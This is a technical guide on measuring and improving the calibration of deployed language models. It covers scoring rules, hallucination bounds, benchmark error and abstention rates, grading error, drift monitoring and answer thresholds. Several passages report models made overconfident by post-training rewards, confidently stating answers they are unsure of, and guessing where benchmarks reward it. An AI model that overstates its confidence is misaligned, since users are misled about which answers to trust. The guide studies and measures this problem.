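# How developers can improve the calibration of deployed language models

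## What calibration is and why training erodes it

Companies build chat assistants and question-answering products on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These products sometimes give wrong answers, which usually read just like the right ones. Users can work with a fallible source if it tells them which answers are doubtful, and calibration makes those warnings trustworthy.

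Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being correct. It may be a number in the reply, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or a probability inside the model that users don't see. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

### Two weather forecasters

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. Ana, a forecaster, announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days to take an umbrella. Her colleague Ben announces 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry day. Taken at face value, his forecasts are badly calibrated, since it never rains on his 80% days. But a listener who works out his habit can predict the rain without error.

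Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, so Ana scores 0.5 and Ben scores 1. Ben's forecasts are easier to fix than Ana's. An editor could print 100% whenever he says 90% and 0% whenever he says 80%. Relabelling wouldn't help Ana's forecasts, because she says the same thing every day.

Calibration also has looser and stricter definitions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with the loosest, which requires only that a forecaster's average prediction match the overall share of rainy days. They then cite a much stricter definition from Dawid (1982), which requires that, for every value t, it rain on about a fraction t of the days with forecast t. In this town, where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who alternates between 0% and 60%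 regardless of the weather meets the loose definition but not the strict one, because it rains on about 30% of the days with either forecast.

In a hypothetical test, a question-answering product answers 1,000 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 80% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
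| 60% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The product is more like Ben than Ana. It is overconfident at every confidence level, by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, but its accuracy does rise with its confidence.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Two such rules matter most for language models. In both, p is the stated confidence and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

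Brier score = average of (p − y)², lower is better

Log score = average of ln p for right answers and ln(1 − p) for wrong ones, higher is better

To see why the Brier score rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster privately thinks an answer has probability q of being right, and reports p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

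Its derivative with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is zero only at p = q, and the second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum. Any other report raises the expected penalty by (p − q)². The same steps work for the log score. The derivative of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero at p = q.

Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q). For a forecaster who thinks q is 70%, this falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 100%.

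The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer by at most 1, while the log score's penalty grows without limit as confidence in that answer approaches 100%. Under the log score, a wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −9.2 at 99.99%.

On the 1,000 invented questions, the product's Brier score is 0.235. If it had reported the true shares of 80%, 60% and 30%, the score would have been 0.194, so miscalibration added 0.041. A product with no discrimination, which attached the overall accuracy of 64% to every answer, would have scored 0.230. The overconfidence therefore more than cancels the benefit of separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

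### Why next-word prediction tends to produce calibrated models

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. At each position in the training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is the log score with its sign reversed. If a phrase continues with "Paris" in 70% of cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%.

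Kalai and colleagues turn this into an argument about whole texts. They take the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for A minus the share of A in the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change to s in one direction lowers the loss, which means training had not reached a minimum. They call the size of the difference δ and expect it to be small in any model flexible enough to allow this adjustment.

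The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than Dawid's requirement or a low expected calibration error (the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy). Also, the model matches the text people write, so when many people repeat the same mistake, it can reproduce that mistake at the right frequency and still be wrong about the world.

### Why a calibrated model still invents birthdays

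A model with calibrated probabilities can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn.

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. But in the training data, a sentence that begins by announcing someone's birthday nearly always goes on to give a date. A model that imitates the data will therefore write a date even when it doesn't know the birthday, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

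Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, prove that such errors are unavoidable for a calibrated pretrained model, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. They do it by comparing writing with a simpler task, that of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the simpler task is an even mix of statements from the training distribution and errors picked at random. The model serves as the judge, and a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

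error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Every error that wrongly passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes these errors at least as often as they appear among randomly picked errors. Valid statements that wrongly fail leave the model with probability to place elsewhere. Calibration (small δ) keeps the model from putting much of that probability on the statements that pass, and the failing valid statements can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest has to go to errors. With birthdays, both corrections are small because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern in the data helps to tell them apart.

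This implies that the rate of hallucinations (plausible, confident falsehoods) is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once, which someone could in principle compute from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

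The bound would hold even if a model memorised every fact that appears only once in its training data. The share of such facts is used to estimate how much training missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up yet. The full bound in the 2025 preprint subtracts three terms from the once-seen share: 2/364 for birthdays, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With a billion examples and a once-seen share of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% minus δ. The bound assumes a simplified setting in which each question has one right answer, drawn at random, and one way to write it. It is nearly tight in that setting, since the preprint also describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the once-seen share.

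A finished product can still avoid inventing facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers only from a lookup table and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Such a system has a large δ, and they conclude in the Nature article that a well-behaved finished model should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration to the distribution of training text. A product that declines to name a birthday it doesn't know departs from that distribution, but its confidence is still well calibrated for users if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

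### What post-training changes

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is seldom a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evidence favours the first by 60 to 40, and the model gives the first with probability p. The pretraining loss is lowest when p is 60%. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which rises until p reaches 100%. This training pushes the model towards always giving the first answer. That is the best choice if it must pick one, but anyone who reads p as confidence will see certainty about an answer that is right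 60% of the time.

Other pressures can have the same effect. Human raters may prefer confident answers, and benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess.

The best-known evidence of this damage is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions against how often the chosen letter was right, before and after reinforcement learning (plots reprinted by Kalai and colleagues). The pretrained model was well calibrated, but after post-training its probabilities matched the observed accuracy less closely. This result fits the arithmetic above, but it covers only one old model and one question format, and it uses probabilities read from inside the model. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show which part of the training did the harm.

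### Deployed models in late 2026

For factual questions, a developer needs three rates that add up to 100%: accuracy (right), error (wrong) and abstention (declined). Accuracy alone can mislead badly. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

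Much of the current public data comes from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. If this rate, h, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, and a is the model's accuracy, then the overall error rate is h(1 − a) and the abstention rate is (1 − h)(1 − a).

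Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It ranks Astra's accuracy second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't give the percentage, which is needed to work out how often Astra answers wrongly. At 50% accuracy, Astra would be wrong on about 30% of all questions and abstain on 20%; at 70%, it would be wrong on 18% and abstain on 12%.

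Google's Gemini 4 models appear to guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience when it launched in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Secondary reports disagree about its hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) puts it at 4.2%, while *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports a rise to 11% from 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Voss's figure is so close to Huxiu's for Argon that a mix-up between the two models seems possible. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped benchmark questions that had become too easy or were already public, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones. Voss places Carbon among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If that is right, Carbon is wrong on at most about 2% of all questions by Voss's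 rate or about 6% by Huxiu's, and it may decline as many as half. The newer Gemini 4 Neon improves slightly on Carbon overall, but the gains listed in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) are in office-type tasks, visual reasoning and coding.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, but its predecessors provide better evidence of how Claude models trade errors against abstentions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, which suggests that the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right.

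*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web digest of Anthropic's documentation, gives a fuller breakdown for the older Claude Mythos Preview. On a multilingual factual test, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "Unsure" on 55.2%. If those were the only other outcomes, it was right on 32.7%. Its error rate could then be reported as 12% of all questions, 27% of its answers other than "Unsure", or 18% of the questions it didn't get right. A developer comparing vendors has to check which rate each vendor reports.

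None of these rates measures calibration. A model that guesses often could still be calibrated if it attached a suitably low confidence to each guess, but the available evidence suggests that models often don't. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Kalai and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA and stated the scoring in each question. When a wrong answer cancelled out three or nine right ones, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

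## Measuring calibration before and after launch

Developers usually can't look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave a calibration figure, though all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks. Even a published figure would describe only the model without the product built around it, tested on someone else's questions. A product adds its own instructions, search tools and users, and any of these can change how often answers given with 80% confidence are right. Developers therefore have to measure calibration in their own product. For each test answer, they need the confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is right, and most of the work is in making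 those judgments.

### Collecting the questions

The test questions should be a random sample of what users ask. Before launch, the team can instead sample questions from a pilot or from archived search queries and support requests. Questions the team writes itself tend to be clearer than real ones, and they cover only the topics the team thought of.

Test questions may also be too easy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a system that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy). For example, a product that states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 93% of an easy test right has an ECE of 0.02, but this doesn't show whether its confidence is calibrated on hard questions.

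A random sample may contain few questions that the product has no way of answering, so the team should add some, such as questions that rest on a false premise or ask about private facts or future events. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which asked for facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. On these, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they guessed correctly far more often than that. Presumably some of the questions were easier to guess than they looked, which is worth checking for in the team's own questions.

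When a product answers in free text, any specific answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The team chooses how many of these questions to include, and that choice affects the scores. The hypothetical product from the previous section has an ECE of 0.195 on its 1,000 questions. If the team added 100 unanswerable questions and the product answered them all at 80% confidence, its ECE would rise to 0.25 even though the product hadn't changed. Results on unanswerable questions therefore belong on a separate line.

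The test should run through the whole product, with the same instructions and tools that users get. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested models on citizens' questions about public services and found that including examples in the prompt made the models less accurate, though many developers would expect examples to help.

The team should also keep the questions private and split them into two parts. It can use one part to correct the confidence numbers, as a later section explains, but must not use the other until the final test.

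### Grading the answers and recording confidence

Graders need written rules before they start, covering cases such as whether "the 1990s" is correct if the reference says 1994, or whether a list with four of five names counts. Even careful graders disagree about such cases. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people grade the same model's answers to two sets of questions. The graders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones.

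Hand-grading thousands of answers is expensive, so most teams will use a language model for much of it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a sensible protocol in which the grading model receives the question, the product's answer and a reference answer, and decides only whether the two answers match. It doesn't judge the facts from its own knowledge, which might be as mistaken as the product's. The paper also uses different grading models for its training and test data, so that a method can't score well by learning one grader's tendencies.

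According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), matching against a reference can fail to recognize correct answers that are less specific than the reference, or that give only some of the answers to a question with many.

Developers should record whichever kind of confidence the product will use. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it writes out is not, or the reverse, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is calibrated. Developers should also record the topic, the date and the versions of the model and the instructions, because without these nobody will be able to explain a change in calibration six months later.

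Some answers, such as refusals, have no usable confidence. In their multiple-choice test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored them as random guesses at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. For free-text questions, which have no natural guessing rate, the team can compute calibration over the answers given, as long as it reports the share of questions declined next to the result.

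### The reliability diagram and the scores

A reliability diagram plots the confidence of each group of answers, called a bin, on the horizontal axis and the share of those answers that were right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated product has all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The three points for the invented product are (95%, 80%), (80%, 60%) and (60%, 30%). All lie below the diagonal, though they rise from left to right.

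The ECE is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the 500 answers at 95% add 400 × 0.0025 + 100 × 0.9025 = 91.25. Dividing by the 1,000 questions gives 0.091.

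| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Gap | Added to ECE | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 80% | 15 points | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 20 points | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 30 points | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| All (mean 83.5%) | 100% | 64% | 19.5 points | 0.195 | 0.235 |

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The product gave 640 right answers and 360 wrong ones, which makes 230,400 possible pairs. The 400 right answers at 95% confidence rank above the 260 wrong answers at lower levels, which gives 104,000 pairs. The 180 right answers at 80% rank above the 140 wrong ones at 60%, which adds 25,200. The remaining right answers have no wrong answers below them. Another 70,000 pairs are ties, which add 35,000.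 The total is 164,200, and dividing it by 230,400 gives an AUROC of 0.71.

### Why one score is not enough

If the team labels every answer "64%", the product's overall accuracy, users can't tell from the label which answers to trust. Ana's daily forecast of 30% has the same problem.

| | Original product | 64% on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Mean confidence | 83.5% | 64% |
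| ECE | 0.195 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.5 |

A team that chose between the two versions by ECE or Brier score would pick the useless one. Using AUROC, it would pick the right one, but AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not on whether they match the model's accuracy. A product that stated 99%, 98% and 97% instead of 95%, 80% and 60% would still have an AUROC of 0.71.

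The Brier score can be split into parts that show what happened:

Brier score = base-rate term − resolution + reliability

The base-rate term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. The invented product has a resolution of 0.036 and a reliability term of 0.041, so its score is 0.230 − 0.036 + 0.041 = 0.235. Both terms are zero for the constant 64%, so its score is 0.230.

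A similar trade-off appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, the models' written confidence had a lower ECE than a "behavioral consensus" signal. It did so by staying near the overall accuracy, and it never went above 50% in nine of the ten model-and-task combinations. The consensus signal had twice the resolution and the best Brier score, 0.147.

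Brier scores are also hard to compare across different questions, because the base-rate term changes with accuracy. A product that got everything wrong while stating 40% confidence would score 0.16, far better than 0.235. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a similar case. Llama 3's accuracy collapsed in Chinese, where it had its worst ECE but nearly its best Brier score among non-English languages.

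For a factual product, a reasonable minimum is a reliability diagram that shows the number of answers in each bin, plus accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

### How many bins and how many answers

The invented product uses only three confidence levels, so each level is a natural bin. When confidence can take any value, someone has to choose the bins and may make them too wide or too narrow.

In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. For example, half the answers in a bin from 80% to 90% might carry 82% confidence and be right 92% of the time, while the other half carry 88% and are right 78% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence is off by 10 points in each half. The invented product is overconfident at every level, so none of its errors cancel, and a single bin holding all 1,000 answers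 would give the same ECE of 0.195.

Narrow bins can make a product look worse calibrated than it is. Each bin holds few answers, so its measured accuracy is noisy. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the noise in different bins doesn't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated product gives 1,000 answers with confidences near 80%. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 with 10 bins of 100 answers, and about 0.07 with 50 bins of 20.

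Published rules of thumb suggest about 10 bins for 1,000 answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, which gives 10 if the constant is 1. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a logarithmic rule that gives 11, and puts the same number of answers in each bin because equal-width bins are nearly empty at rarely used confidence levels. The exact number of bins often matters little. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every setting from 10 to 25 bins. But ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same binning method and similar sample sizes.

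A team can also estimate how much of its ECE is noise by simulating perfect calibration. It keeps the recorded confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. For the invented product, the simulated ECE averages about 0.015, so a measured ECE of 0.195 clearly reflects real miscalibration, while 0.02 could be noise.

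Each point on the diagram needs an error bar too. For a point based on n answers with accuracy a, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 80% | ± 3.5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 60% | ± 5.5 points |
| 60% | 200 | 30% | ± 6.4 points |

The margins are much smaller than the gaps of 15, 20 and 30 points, so 1,000 questions are enough to show that this product is overconfident, but too few for fine adjustments. To know the accuracy of the 95% group to within 2 points, the team would have to grade about 1,500 answers in that group. A group of 20 answers with 30% accuracy has a margin of 20 points, so the team could conclude only that the group's true accuracy is probably below half.

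### When the grader is wrong

These margins are calculated as if every verdict were correct. Of the 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 61 used automated grading, and only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgments.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what this does to measured accuracy. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is θ, the grader will on average report

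(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

Their main example is a grader that fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. It overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. For the invented product, it would measure true accuracies of 80%, 60% and 30% as 78%, 66% and 48%. ECE would fall from 0.195 to 0.151 and AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64, so the team would think the product better calibrated than it is and worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

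The bias can be undone by turning the formula around:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the whole test this gives (0.684 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.64, the true figure. To estimate q₀ and q₁, people grade some of the answers that the automated grader has already graded. The correction adds uncertainty, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every sampling error. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected accuracy would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many answers the automated grader had graded. With a grader that errs only 5% of the time in each direction, the same check would reduce that uncertainty to about 3.5 points. Money is often better spent on improving the grader than on running a poor one over more answers.

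Correcting each confidence group in this way also assumes that the grader errs equally often in all of them, which may well be false. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work showing that answer length can sway both graders and confidence signals, so that their errors are correlated. In their own experiment, they had people and automated graders judge four small models' answers to 300 questions, then ranked seven confidence signals by AUROC. Poor graders hurt the best signals most. For Llama 8B on ordinary trivia, the model's written confidence ranked first under human grading, but fourth or fifth on average under the weaker automated graders, which included exact text matching. A team that compares confidence signals should have people check some answers at every confidence level, including confident answers that the grader marked wrong.

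### Averages that hide a bad topic

A product's calibration can look tolerable overall but be dangerously poor on one subject. Suppose the 500 answers at 95% confidence consist of 400 on general topics, of which 350 are right, and 100 on tax, of which 50 are right. Together they are right 80% of the time, as before. But the general answers are right 87.5% of the time, while a user who asks about tax sees "95%" on answers that are right only half the time.

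Opposite errors can also cancel between topics, as they can within a bin. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, yet slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues show these differences by reporting confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, for each type of question. *Beyond the Final Layer* tested Llama 3 and Aya, another open model, and found both much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. The ODI found that every model in its public-services benchmark varied greatly in quality, with a "long tail" of bad answers that the average doesn't show.

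Breaking results down by topic leaves few answers in each one. A topic with 100 answers at 80% accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, and in a comparison of 20 topics, one will probably look abnormal by chance. It makes sense to choose in advance the few topics where errors would hurt users most, collect extra questions on those, and weight the overall scores so that these topics count only as much as they normally would.

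### Answers that change from one day to the next

The same product can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is a rare public test of this. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 of those questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. One of the five grading criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently.

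Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how common this is, but the inconsistencies show that one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

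The report also found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current, and giving rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Reference answers therefore need a date and someone to update them, and graders can't judge some answers without knowing where the user lives.

Asking each test question once is still enough to estimate average calibration, because lucky and unlucky runs even out over many questions. Repeats show how stable the answers are, which a team needs to know before it can say whether a new version differs from the old one. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their whole test three times. But repeats can't replace additional questions. If a product always gave the same answers, asking 200 questions five times would leave a margin of error of nearly 7 points on overall accuracy, compared with 3 points for 1,000 different questions.

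### What changes after launch

A calibration test describes one product and one set of users at one time, and its results can become outdated when the mix of questions changes. In the example above, tax made up a fifth of the answers at 95% confidence. If that share rises to half as the tax deadline approaches, the overall accuracy of the answers at 95% confidence falls from 80% to 69%, even though the model answers each kind of question as well as before. If a team had corrected the label from 95% to 80%, the label would be wrong again.

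Real shifts can be larger. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to state calibrated confidence on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.03 on new questions of that kind, but averaged 0.21 across six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

The model can change too, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviews evidence that providers often alter deployed models and their interfaces without telling users. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. Word spread through forum posts about a week after the change began. No monitoring system had flagged it, because the model still returned fluent answers and no error messages. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues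 tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

An update that improves a model's calibration can still make the confidence shown to users less accurate. Suppose an update makes the invented product perfectly calibrated, so that its 95% answers are right 95% of the time. A correction left over from the old version would still relabel them as 80%, and users would start to doubt answers they should trust. Teams should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and repeat the calibration test before they move to the next version.

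*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. If results get worse on the fixed set, the system has changed, but if they get worse only on the fresh set, the users' questions have probably changed. *RADE* also suggests measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering and abstaining. This requires no grading, but it can't detect a right answer that has become wrong. It can therefore help select requests for inspection, but it can't replace grading.

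Some disagreement between versions is random. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tracked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A team should first measure that rate by running the old version twice.

### How many graded answers it takes to notice

Developers can spot some warning signs in the logs without grading any answers. For example, if the share of answers at 95% confidence jumps from 50% to 60% within a week, something has changed. But to check whether those answers are still right 80% of the time, developers need people or a checked grader to grade a fresh random sample at regular intervals.

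The table shows how many newly graded answers in the 95% group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Fall in accuracy | If the old accuracy were exactly known | With the launch test of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 35 | about 40 |
| 80% to 70% | about 140 | about 200 |
| 80% to 75% | about 530 | no number is enough |

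The last entry follows from the size of the launch test, which measured the old accuracy only to within 3.5 points. The team therefore can't reliably detect a 5-point drop, however many new answers it grades. It would need about 1,100 graded answers from each period. Anyone who wants to detect small changes later needs a larger test at launch.

These counts are for a single confidence group. Half of the hypothetical product's answers have 95% confidence, so the team would need a sample twice as large if it sampled at random instead of by confidence level. A weekly check at the 5% significance level will also raise two or three false alarms a year. An easy response to an alarm is to grade a second batch before doing anything else.

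### Why user ratings can't replace grading

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce far more verdicts than any team could grade, at almost no cost, but they don't measure whether a response is correct. In interviews and tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily used the thumbs to mark a response as unhelpful or irrelevant, but some looked for another way to report problems they considered more serious. Written comments also mix reports of factual errors with complaints about length or tone, which the annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) have to separate.

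Users ask questions because they don't know the answer, so many can't recognise a wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who looked up information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer. They are probably also more likely to approve of a convincing mistake.

Suppose users approve of 90% of the invented product's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate would be 83%, almost the same as its mean confidence of 83.5%, so a team that treated approval as accuracy would conclude that a badly overconfident product was well calibrated. In principle, Lee and colleagues' correction applies to users as to any other grader. But here it would divide by 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, which would multiply every sampling error by five, and the two approval rates would probably change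 as users came to trust the product more or less.

Ratings are still useful for finding problems. Each week, graders can review a batch of thumbs-down answers and add the real errors to the fixed test set. They should not add these answers to the random sample, because users picked them for being bad and including them would make the product look less accurate than it is.

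## Deciding when to answer and when to decline

Once a team knows how often its model's answers are right at each confidence level, it can decide when the product should abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being right earns on average

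p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering beats abstaining when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the answer threshold. If one wrong answer cancels out three right ones, L is 3 and t is 75%.

The rule is usually credited to Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful inputs. Later work often writes it differently. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is c for abstaining and 1 for an error, and the system answers only if p exceeds 1 − c. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + L). The same paper points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. Errors in confidence therefore do harm only when they move an answer across the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for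 example, the system should answer whether p is 88% or 96%.

Using a single confidence threshold to decide when to answer is no longer the best rule when the confidence estimates contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A question-answering team could similarly correct the confidence estimates before applying a single threshold, or set a threshold for each topic.

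### Choosing the penalty

L is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. The penalties below are only illustrations.

| Type of question | L | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pub-quiz practice | 0.5 | 33% |
| General reference | 3 | 75% |
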